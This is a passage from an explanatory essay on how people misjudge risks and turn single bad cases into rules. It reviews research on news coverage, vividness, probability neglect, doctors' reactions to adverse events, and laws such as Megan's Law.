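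Ranks can also hide large errors. The students who put tornado deaths at 688 instead of 90 were off by a factor of almost eight, but their error moved tornadoes up only four places. If someone believed that terrorism killed ten times as many people as it does but still ranked it last, the method would record no error. This is a serious limitation for anyone setting a rule, because the break-even test depends on the number rather than the rank. Pachur calls the measure conservative but replies that it was sensitive enough to find the bias in the news and in the 1978 estimates. It would still miss a bias that makes people overestimate the number of dramatic deaths without changing their order much.

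The German and Swiss samples were small, and Pachur had worked on both studies (Technical University of Munich, *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death*, 2024). The eight additional datasets reduce both concerns, since other researchers collected them and one included 462 people.

### Why biased news may not bias people

News coverage of causes of death is still lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes' shares of US deaths in 2023 with their shares of coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the US that year,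 it was over 18,000 times.

People who judged frequency by whatever came to mind would get badly wrong answers. Pachur thinks people avoid this by considering where their memories come from. All three main studies had asked people about deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances. People gave higher estimates for causes of death that were common in their social circles, even after he allowed for the true number of deaths (Bayes factor 120). The Bayes factor for a link between news coverage and people's estimates was 0.17, which is evidence against a link.

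Judging by deaths among acquaintances is sensible, because they die of roughly what everyone else dies of. In the Swiss data, deaths in people's circles followed the national figures much more closely than news coverage did. People may therefore use the availability heuristic but apply it mostly to examples they trust. That could also explain why the heuristic misleads people so easily in the laboratory, where someone who has just heard 39 names on one recording has no reason to trust the memory of one name less than another.

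The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The explanation also can't easily account for estimates of very rare dangers, because hardly anyone knows a person who died in a tornado or of botulism. People have to base those estimates on something else, and the news is an obvious candidate.

News may also affect how much people worry about crime. In a survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned that crime would affect them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. But people who already worry about crime, or who live where there is more of it, may follow crime news more closely. Concern about crime is also different from an estimate of how common it is.

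Opinion polls come closer to measuring beliefs about frequency. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over the period. So people can be wrong about whether a dramatic danger is growing even if they rank causes of death fairly well. The surveys don't show that the news caused this mistake. But Pachur's analysis doesn't rule it out, because he looked only at how people judged different causes of death at one time.

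### Does vivid wording have an effect of its own?

A tornado is more dramatic than diabetes, but the two also differ in other ways, so to test whether vividness itself matters, researchers have to describe the same thing in two ways, for example with and without a photograph. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed these experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all", although psychologists had long expected the vivid version to have more influence. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) agreed that vividness often makes no difference to attitudes, and added that it can make them either more or less favourable.

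Some experiments suggest that people are wrong about what influences them. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. In another experiment, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument.

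Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students, and did find an effect. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. A shift of 0.31 means about 62% of people who received the vivid message would be more favourable than the average person who received the plain one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Without the most extreme results, the shifts fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

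Even these estimates may be too high. The analysis left out experiments that reported no significant effect but didn't give the averages, which tends to inflate the result. Blondé and Girandola considered publication bias unlikely, but their plots of the results were lopsided in the way publication bias would make them, and the formal tests narrowly failed to detect it.

The type of vividness may matter too. Personal testimony affected intentions more than other methods did, while concrete wording affected them less. Only five experiments on intentions used testimony, so the finding is tentative, but it is relevant to rules because rule-makers usually hear about an accident through somebody's testimony.

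None of this shows that a vivid account makes an event seem more common. The experiments measured whether people liked a product or intended to follow advice, and both can change without affecting how common people think the event is. In a direct test, two groups would see the same record of accidents. The first group would read a gripping account of one accident, the second would read a plain account of it, and both would then estimate how often such accidents happen.

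### When an accident happens close to home

People seem to know already that the news is not a fair sample, at least when they judge what others die of, so they may not need the usual reminder after a frightening headline. Pachur's results suggest a different danger for rule-makers. People put the most trust in examples from their own organisation or involving someone they know, and the accident that leads to a rule is often one of these.

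Examples from people's own acquaintances are a reliable guide to how common heart disease is, because most people know several people who have had it. They are much less reliable for rare accidents. If one of the twenty teams a manager knows has lost its files, the manager may feel that this happens to one team in twenty, when the true figure could be one in a thousand. Nobody in these studies judged accidents at work, so this is a prediction. It suggests that rule-makers should look for figures from beyond their own circle even when they have ignored the headlines.

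## Does strong emotion make people ignore probability?

Some people refuse to fly after a plane crash even though they accept that the risk is tiny. Their estimate of p, the probability in the break-even test, isn't too high, but it hardly affects what they do. Sunstein (2002) named this pattern in *Probability Neglect* and argued that it distorts laws as well as private choices. Experiments suggest that people respond less to probability when a bad outcome stirs strong feeling. But only some people seem to ignore probability completely, and one of the best-known results has failed to replicate.

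### Why fear doesn't follow the odds

Most theories of risky choice assume that people judge how good or bad each outcome is and how likely it is, then combine the two. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people also react to risks with immediate feelings such as fear and dread, and that when these feelings conflict with the calculation, they often determine what people do.

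Feelings depend heavily on mental images, and an image is much the same whatever the odds. Someone who daydreams about winning a lottery pictures the same thing whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. But they picture something very different if the prize is $10 million rather than $10,000. If this is right, feelings should respond strongly to the size of an outcome and only weakly to its probability.

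Several older experiments with electric shocks fit this prediction. People knew how likely they were to get a shock at the end of a countdown, and researchers measured their heart rate and skin conductance while they waited. Stronger shocks produced more arousal, but the probability of a shock made no difference unless it was zero.

People can feel much the same about a small risk and a large one and still act differently. Weber and Hsee asked people how much they would pay for various risky investments and how much they would worry while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probabilities of gain and loss much more than the worry did.

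Feelings may affect the decision itself when people buy insurance. In one study, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism. No set of probabilities can justify that. The word "terrorist" may have made people stop thinking about probability, or it may have reminded them of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked (the availability heuristic). Sunstein concedes that these explanations are often hard to tell apart in practice.

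### The shock and the kiss

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared affect-rich outcomes, which stir strong feeling, with affect-poor ones. In one experiment, people imagined a study that carried some chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock, or of a $20 penalty. They then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. These are the median prices:

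| Outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as high, people were willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

The break-even test shows how far these prices are from being proportional to the probabilities. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a certain shock is worth about $10.10, so paying $7 makes sense only if the chance of a shock is at least 69%. People paid it at 1%. The overweighting ratio is the break-even probability divided by the probability at which people still take the precaution, so for the shock it was about 69. For the $20 penalty, people paid $1, which breaks even at a 5% chance, so the ratio was 5. People gave too much weight to the unlikely harm in both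 cases, but far more for the shock.

Different people priced the 1% and 99% chances, so each ratio compares two groups. Someone who sees only one probability may find it hard to judge. Calculating 1% of a $20 penalty is also easier than calculating 1% of a shock, so part of the difference could have nothing to do with emotion.

In another experiment, people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and a sum of cash. They preferred the cash when either prize was certain, but the kiss when both prizes had the same low probability. If the cash is worth more than the kiss, a 1% chance of the cash should also be worth more than a 1% chance of the kiss. Distorting probability in the same way for both prizes can't explain the switch. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that people distort it differently for kisses and for cash.

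The kiss result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 studies, including this one, each in about half of its 125 samples, which had 15,305 participants in total. The effect was very small and in the opposite direction to the original, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications. The odds of choosing the emotional prize were 13% lower when it was uncertain. If half of the participants had chosen a certain kiss, about 47% would have chosen an unlikely one.

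That is strong evidence against the kiss effect but provides little evidence about the shock prices, and the record lists no other replication of the 2001 paper. Hsee and Rottenstreich also claimed in 2004 that emotion makes people less sensitive to amounts. Feldman and Tam repeated that work in 2021 and confirmed that monetary value mattered less to people receiving music books than to people receiving cash. The effect was small, though, and FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* classes the replication as mixed overall.

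### From private fear to public law

Sunstein used the shock experiment to explain why governments regulate some remote risks heavily. When a bad outcome is easy to picture, people demand that the government act, even if the outcome is very unlikely. Politicians and campaigners can increase this demand by describing the worst case. Jurors and officials may also neglect probability, because they know the harm happened and care less that it was unlikely beforehand. All this can lead to expensive rules that prevent little harm.

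Sunstein thought American courts already had a partial remedy. In a 1980 case, the leading opinion in the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before it regulated a substance. But he also thought governments should sometimes take unfounded fear into account. Fear is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so if reassurance fails, a rule could be worthwhile just for calming people down, provided this benefit exceeds the cost.

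To test the role of emotion, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half of the students read only that the disease was cancer, and the others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The average answers were:

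| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the average price by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 students.

Students were willing to pay $108 more to avoid the larger risk than the smaller one when the description was gruesome, and a similar $123 more when it was plain. If they had multiplied probability by severity, a worse death would have raised both prices by the same percentage. Instead, the gruesome wording seems to have added a roughly fixed amount, $62 for the smaller risk and $47 for the larger. This would make sense if people pay to get rid of a feeling that hardly depends on the odds. With so few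 students, however, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The experiment gives better evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even without a gruesome description. Across both descriptions, students were willing to pay, on average, only slightly more than twice as much when the risk was ten times higher, a statistically significant increase. Those who read the plain description were in effect willing to pay $71 million per cancer prevented at the lower risk but $19 million at the higher one. The answer options may have contributed to this, because students couldn't choose a price between zero and $25. But a study by Kunreuther and colleagues also found a weak response, with people offering about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million.

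To show that fear makes people respond to a risk the same way whatever its probability, a study has to compare that risk with a less frightening one of the same size. Few studies of actual laws can do this. Sunstein's explanation of regulation is plausible, but he infers it from what individuals say they would pay to avoid a risk.

Sunstein also reports that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by neglecting it. In one unpublished study, frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. Someone who writes a rule for others to follow may lack this incentive.

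### Two explanations for a flat response

Psychologists have proposed two ways in which emotion could make people less sensitive to probability. The first is that people still multiply, but with a distorted probability. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, the value of a gamble with one possible loss x is

V = w(p) · v(x).

Here v(x) is how bad the loss seems, and w(p) is a decision weight that takes the place of the probability. One standard formula for the weight is

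w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. Lowering γ makes the curve flatter across most of its range and steeper near 0 and 1, so people respond less to most changes in probability. Raising δ lifts the curve, giving the loss more weight at every probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee thought emotion makes the function more curved, which means a lower γ. Rottenstreich and Shu later suggested that dread also raises the curve.

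Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, estimated both numbers from people's choices. On average, γ was 0.49 and δ was 1.72 for losses of money, compared with 0.34 and 5.58 for medical side effects. For a 1% chance of a side effect, these averages give

w(1%) = (5.58 × 0.209) / (5.58 × 0.209 + 0.997) ≈ 0.54,

because 0.01^0.34 is about 0.209 and 0.99^0.34 is about 0.997. The same sum for money gives 0.15. These are the weights at other probabilities:

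| Probability | Weight for money | Weight for side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Lowering γ alone would raise the weight of a 1% chance from 0.15 to 0.27, and raising δ alone would raise it to 0.37. The table is only an illustration, since individuals differed a great deal from these averages. The weights alone don't determine prices, because the model also adjusts how bad each loss seems.

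The second explanation is that people ignore the probabilities. Someone following the minimax rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, which a patient would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid, and another has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, which the patient would pay 25 francs to avoid. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a patient minimizing expected loss would choose the second drug, while one following the minimax rule would choose the first, even if it were certain to cause fever.

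The two explanations make the same prediction as γ approaches zero, because the weight then approaches δ/(δ + 1) for every probability except 0 and 1. With all risks weighted equally, people choose the smaller loss, as the minimax rule predicts. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to find out whether people are still somewhat sensitive to probability.

### Side effects and their price in money

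*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) compared emotional and unemotional choices by the same person. Students at the University of Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as insomnia, depression or memory loss. They then made 13 choices between drugs that each had some chance of a side effect, and 13 choices between gambles with the same probabilities but with their own prices in place of the side effects.

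If only price and probability mattered, people would choose the same way both times. But the 40 students in the first study reversed 46% of their choices, and the 96 students in a later study reversed 43%. If the two choices were unrelated, about 50% would be reversed. Students picked the option with the lower expected loss more often when the choice involved money (61% against 49% in the first study, and 72% against 57% in the later one).

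Pachur and colleagues then checked whether expected value or the minimax rule better fitted each student's choices. Suter and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 82 people and 44 choices of each kind, but replaced expected value with prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities. The table gives the percentage of people whom each model described best.

| Study | Outcome | Model that uses probability | Minimax rule | Neither |
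|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 people | Money | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| | Side effects | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Pachur and colleagues, 96 people | Money | 73 | 21 | 6 |
| | Side effects | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 people | Money | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| | Side effects | 29 | 31 | 40 |
| Suter and colleagues, 40 people who also saw their prices | Money | 92.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| | Side effects | 32.5 | 22.5 | 45 |

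In every comparison, the minimax rule describes more people when side effects are at stake, but the share varies greatly. The 76% figure probably overestimates how many people ignore probability, because that analysis could only classify people who used probabilities but distorted them as following expected value, minimax or neither. When Suter and colleagues allowed for distortion, minimax described less than a third of people, and the largest group fitted neither model.

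Pachur and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to their students' choices, but only by pooling everyone's answers. For side effects, it did as well as the minimax rule. This is expected, because the best estimate of γ in both side-effect studies was 0.001, which makes the two models almost identical.

The last two rows of the table address the objection that it is harder to multiply a side effect by a probability than a sum of money. Half of the people in this experiment saw the price they had put on each side effect next to its name, such as "fever (15 Sfr)", and this made no reliable difference to their choices.

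A more troubling possibility is that the prices may have been too low. Students said they would be more upset by a side effect than by paying the sum they had named to avoid it, and in the first study the gap was larger for memory loss than for fatigue. In the example above, if insomnia were as bad as losing 35 francs, its expected loss would be 3.50 francs. Avoiding it would then be sensible, but the researchers would still count the choice as minimax. Pachur and colleagues repeated their analysis using the students' ratings of how upset they would be instead of prices, and got very similar results. This weakens the objection, though a rating from 1 to 10 is also a rough measure of how bad something is.

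Suter and colleagues looked for the same effect within each type of outcome. People were less sensitive to probability for the more upsetting side effects (γ = 0.22) than for the milder ones (γ = 0.29), and for the more upsetting losses of money (γ = 0.23) than for the less upsetting ones (γ = 0.42). But the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so size might explain the difference for money.

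The evidence is weaker for pleasant outcomes. In a study by Pachur and colleagues, 80 students chose between chances of winning hotel extras, such as a sea view. A rule based only on the best outcome described 39% of them, compared with 4% when the prizes were money. In the pooled data, however, sensitivity to probability (γ) was about the same for hotel extras and money, and prospect theory described the choices between hotel extras clearly better than the rule that ignores probability. Together with the failed replication of the kiss experiment, this suggests that emotion reduces sensitivity to probability mainly when people fear something, and may not do so at all for pleasant outcomes.

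### Complete neglect or reduced sensitivity?

In the study with 96 students, Pachur and colleagues hid each outcome and probability behind a box on a computer screen and recorded which boxes people opened. These are the average numbers of clicks per choice:

| | Clicks on outcomes | Clicks on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 5.58 | 5.53 |
| Side effects | 4.46 | 4.00 |

People looked at probabilities 28% less often when the choice involved side effects, but they also looked at outcomes 20% less often, so most of the change was a general drop in how much they looked up. Even people whose choices fitted the minimax rule opened probability boxes 4.36 times per choice, enough to open each of the four boxes once, although the rule doesn't use probabilities. They may have read the numbers and then given them little or no weight.

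Reduced sensitivity is therefore a better description of the average person than complete neglect. This also fits the shock prices, because people paid somewhat more to avoid a 99% chance of a shock than a 1% chance. A minority may ignore probability altogether when the outcome is upsetting. Alternatively, each person may combine a calculation with a feeling that ignores the odds. Suter and colleagues tested a model of this kind and found that the feeling had a weight of 0.44 for side effects and 0.20 for money. But the model did not describe people's choices any better than the other two, and it left just as many people unexplained.

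All of these choices were hypothetical, and most participants were students. Participants also saw the exact probabilities, unlike people who learn about a danger by seeing outcomes one at a time.

Pachur and colleagues point out that the two explanations need different remedies. If people give small probabilities too much weight, drawing less attention to those probabilities might help. If people ignore probabilities, making the numbers more prominent would be better, for instance with a grid of icons that shows how many people out of a thousand would be harmed.

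Experiments by Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein describes, suggest that more information helps people attend to probability but may not be enough. People felt more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, the difference still matched the effect of a 2,000-fold increase.

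## How does one bad case become a general rule?

Someone who turns a misjudged risk into a rule repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers. People make a rule from an accident by treating it as a guide to a whole class of cases, and laboratory experiments show that they do this very readily. Medical records show that experienced professionals also react when something goes wrong, but their reactions are mostly smaller than the experiments might suggest, and often temporary.

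### When people know that a case is unusual

In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett asked students to read a magazine article about a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. Some students also saw figures suggesting that such long spells were normal, while others saw figures suggesting that most people left welfare much sooner. Both groups thought less of welfare recipients than students who had not read the article, and the figures made little difference. In another experiment, people watched an interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. Those who saw the humane guard thought better of guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, even when the researchers had told them that the man was highly unusual.

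After a real accident, people can argue about how typical it was. In these experiments, the researchers had settled that question in advance, so a large shift in opinion was a mistake. But only opinions shifted, and nobody had to write a rule or bear its consequences.

*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined earlier experiments that compared anecdotes with statistics. Statistics persuaded people more when the subject stirred little emotion, but anecdotes persuaded them more when it involved a severe threat, their health or something that affected them personally. A meeting about a serious accident will usually involve at least one of these three. Someone who writes a rule for strangers may be harder to sway with an anecdote, because the danger isn't their own.

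### Doctors who saw a patient bleed

Medicine offers better evidence about behaviour, because hospitals and insurers record what doctors do before and after a bad outcome. The best-known study concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The drug warfarin prevents many of these strokes but sometimes causes severe bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) examined whether doctors in Ontario prescribed warfarin less often after one of their patients had bled.

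The study began with 116,200 patients aged 66 or over, of whom 3,921 later went to hospital with severe bleeding while taking warfarin. It identified 530 doctors who had treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after it. These doctors prescribed warfarin to 48.5% of the patients they treated before the bleed and 41.9% of those they treated after it. After adjustment for the patients' own risks, the odds of a prescription were 21% lower after the bleed (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). Because the interval reaches 1.00, which would mean no change, this result on its own only just counts as evidence of a change.

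The reaction grew stronger later. Choudhry and colleagues repeated the comparison for the rest of the year, and for doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking warfarin. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors prescribed less warfarin than before the event, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Days after the event | Patient bled on warfarin | Patient had a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
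| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

The lowest odds ratio, 0.60, means that about 36% of patients got warfarin instead of 48%. The doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, another kind of heart medicine, about as often as before, so they had not become more cautious about drugs in general.

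This was probably an overreaction. Bleeding is a well-known risk of warfarin, so doctors learned very little from one more bleed. More than nine in ten of the patients were at high risk of a stroke, both before and after the bleed, and about half of them were already not taking the drug. Some of those patients will have had a good reason to avoid it, but doctors in general were prescribing too little warfarin, and the bleed led them to prescribe even less.

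Doctors may also have learned from the bleed to choose their patients more carefully. If so, prescriptions should have fallen mainly for people prone to bleeding. Choudhry and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients' bleeding risk but did not report whether the fall was concentrated in that group.

### Harm done and harm allowed

A stroke in an untreated patient made almost no difference to how much warfarin doctors prescribed in the first six months afterward. If doctors simply gave too much weight to recent events, the stroke should have led them to prescribe more.

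Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors avoid the choices they would most regret, which the physician Alvan Feinstein called the "chagrin factor". A doctor causes harm when a patient bleeds on warfarin but only allows it when an untreated patient has a stroke. Yusuke Nakamura, who cited the study as a member of a Japanese committee on compensation for the side effects of cancer drugs, said that doctors see the stroke as the disease getting worse and not as something they did. Memory could also play a part, because a bleed immediately brings warfarin to mind, while a stroke is less likely to remind a doctor that the patient wasn't prescribed it.

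A patient deciding whether to take warfarin needs to weigh how likely a bleed and a stroke are, and how bad each would be. The patient has little reason to care whether the doctor would be causing the harm or allowing it. Many people think causing harm is worse, and medicine has a long tradition of telling doctors to do no harm. But a doctor who secretly counts the bleed double is putting their own peace of mind ahead of the patient's interests.

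The evidence that doctors ignored strokes is weaker than the evidence that they reacted to bleeds, because the study could reliably detect only a rise of 30% or more in the odds of a prescription. In the second half of the year, the odds were 22% and 23% higher than before the stroke. This might be chance, or doctors might have learned more slowly from strokes than from bleeds.

### Reactions that fade

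Doctors in other fields reacted less strongly. Keating, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy*, studied 30,704 American doctors with patients aged 65 or over. A colonoscopy examines the bowel and can find cancer early, but it occasionally causes bleeding or tears the bowel. Of the doctors studied, 4,864 had at least one patient who went to hospital or died because of such a complication. In the second quarter after that, the doctor's other patients had 2.1% fewer colonoscopies than expected. The number then returned to normal. An average doctor's patients had about ten colonoscopies a year, so the decline was roughly one colonoscopy for every 19 doctors.

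Keating and colleagues checked whether doctors had become more selective. Patients over 75 benefit less from a colonoscopy and face more risk, so a doctor who had learned something about the risk should have cut back more for them. The decline was similar for older and younger patients, which looks more like general unease than a better understanding of who is at risk. The change also did not spread to the doctor's colleagues in the same practice.

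In both studies, a treatment or test had harmed a patient, so the doctors may have felt guilty or worried about being sued. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) looked at what happened after doctors had correctly diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. The data cover 416,720 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients who were short of breath. Patients cannot sue doctors at these hospitals for malpractice.

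When patients were short of breath, doctors normally tested 9% of them for a clot. In the ten days after diagnosing one, they tested another 1.4% of these patients, or about one in 72. They tested for unrelated conditions as often as before, and diagnosing a collapsed lung did not change how often they tested for clots. The average doctor in the data treated 56 patients who were short of breath, and 1.2% of such visits ended with a clot diagnosis, so one case could stand out.

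Ly found no clear increase after the first ten days, but could not rule out that the earlier increase continued at the same level. We also can't tell whether the additional tests were a mistake. If doctors had been missing clots before, a reminder would have improved their decisions. Comparing how many clots the tests found before and after the diagnosis doesn't help, because the study's design excludes diagnosed clots from the period before.

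Singh (2021), a health economist, found a similar reaction among doctors in a study of more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two academic hospitals. After a vaginal birth with complications, the doctor was 3.6% more likely to deliver the next baby by caesarean, and after a complicated caesarean, 3.4% more likely to choose a vaginal birth, according to AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*, a press release from the journal's publisher. These changes are small. Even after an uncomplicated birth, doctors switched methods for about 22% of their next deliveries, according to figures in ACSH's *You're Only as Good as Your Last Case*.

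Li and Colby (2021) point out in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* that switching would make sense if the next patient were very similar to the last one. But consecutive patients usually have little in common medically. The reaction depended only on the most recent delivery, not on the two or three before it, and it disappeared after 72 hours. A doctor who was learning about the risks of caesareans would have no reason to disregard that knowledge a few days later.

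Singh is more careful about calling this a bias, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. The patients' outcomes are some evidence of bias. After these switches, mothers and babies were slightly more likely to die, and mothers needed more outpatient visits. But doctors may also switch when a birth is already going badly, and Singh can account for this only as far as the medical records describe it.

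Experience did not reliably protect doctors from such reactions. In Keating's study, only the younger doctors ordered fewer colonoscopies after a complication, but in Singh's study, the more experienced doctors switched more often.

Surgeons describe similar caution that wears off. Laverty, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 British surgeons for *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*. Many said they took fewer risks for a while after an operation went wrong, then returned to their usual level. Trainees may find it harder to recover their confidence. Ginzberg, Gasior and colleagues (2024) ran a survey at one American institution for *Surgeon and Surgical Trainee Experiences After Adverse Patient Events*, in which 51 of 78 trainees said adverse events had made them afraid to attempt difficult or high-risk procedures. That figure includes anyone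 who felt this even "a little", and fewer than half of the trainees who received the survey completed it.

Apart from the warfarin study, the measured effects of one bad case are small, and most fade within days or months. Fading is a crude correction, but it limits the damage. A written rule, however, doesn't fade. If an obstetrician had turned a bad caesarean into hospital policy, the policy would still apply years after everyone had forgotten the patient. An AI agent's memory notes can persist in the same way.

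### A death that became a rule

People sometimes make such a rule only for themselves. In *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine family doctors in Germany about when they send patients with chest pain to a specialist. One doctor described a nurse with back pain who asked to see an orthopaedic specialist. The doctor recorded her heartbeat and found that she was having a heart attack. She needed resuscitation in the ambulance and later died.

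The doctor had made no mistake, but said that the death "affected me very deeply". When women have chest pain, or nausea and back pain, the doctor said, "then I always think of the worst case". The doctor no longer takes any risks and sends patients to hospital on the slightest suspicion.

Part of this is reasonable learning. The case reminded the doctor that a heart attack can feel like a bad back, and the doctor now watches for a specific set of symptoms. The problem is the resolution to take no risks at all, because it sets the break-even probability close to zero, however burdensome a hospital visit is for the patient.

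Even so, the rule is not obviously wrong. According to figures that Winkler and colleagues cite, about 3.6% of people who see a family doctor with chest pain have a heart attack or a closely related emergency. If going to hospital always prevented the harm, it would be worth sending all these patients as long as a missed emergency was at least 28 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, and many people would say it is much worse than that. But "the slightest suspicion" also covers patients whose chance of an emergency is, say, one in a thousand after the doctor has examined them, and sending them would be worth it only if a missed emergency was at least a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

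Hospital treatment can also do harm, as another doctor in the same study learned. An 82-year-old woman who had to stop twice when climbing her stairs saw a heart specialist and had bypass surgery. She developed heart failure and a severe infection, and died six months later. Her doctor was sure she would otherwise still be alive, and drew the opposite lesson: "wait and see first".

Both doctors work in the same region and see the same kinds of illness, but after two different deaths, one became quicker to refer patients to hospital and the other became slower. At least one of their rules must be wrong for many patients, and neither doctor could tell which from the death that prompted their own rule. They would need to know how many patients with similar symptoms turn out to be seriously ill, and how many come to harm in hospital.

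### Judges and legislators

Courts routinely make rules from single cases, because a judge who decides a dispute often also sets a precedent for later ones. Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that this is a poor way to make rules. The judge sees the people in the courtroom in great detail but can only imagine the others the rule will affect, and so may assume that their cases are similar. Those cases are often different, because people tend to settle ordinary disputes without going to court.

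The legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) that looking at one case at a time, as courts do, leads people into some errors but helps them avoid others, so neither courts nor legislatures are better lawmakers in general. Legislatures can look at statistics for a whole class of cases before they act, but they can also pass a law because of a single story.

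Megan's Law is one example. In 1994, a man previously convicted of sexual offences against children murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka, who lived across the street from him in New Jersey. Her parents did not know about his convictions. About three months later, the state passed a law that requires the authorities to warn residents about certain sex offenders living nearby, and similar laws followed across the United States.

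*Megan's Law* (Zgoba and colleagues, 2008) evaluated the New Jersey law and found no sign that it had reduced reoffending or the number of victims. *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) compared states that had introduced such laws at different times, and its results were more mixed. Making offenders register with the police seemed to reduce offences, mainly those against people the offender knew. Warning the public seemed to deter people not on the register but make those on it more likely to reoffend. One possible reason is that offenders shunned by their neighbours have less to lose by returning to crime.

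Legislators could have known exactly how rare such murders are and still have overestimated e, the share of the harm that a warning prevents. Megan might well have lived if her parents had known about the offender, so warning parents seems like the natural remedy. But one case can't show how often parents would act on a warning, or how offenders would behave once everyone knew about them.

The evidence supports police registration more than public warnings. Legislators in 1994 had none of this research, so trying both was not clearly unreasonable. Keeping a rule unchanged after the evidence has come in is harder to defend, but a law named after a murdered child is especially hard to repeal.

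### When there is only one event to learn from

Organisations sometimes have to learn before they have enough cases for statistics. An army fights few wars, and the operator of a nuclear power station can't wait for several meltdowns before changing its procedures. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how institutions can learn in such situations.

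They recommended getting more information out of each event. Investigators can look at many aspects of what happened besides the final outcome, and ask people with different roles and interests to interpret it. They can also study near misses, which are more common than disasters, and work through events that could have happened but didn't.

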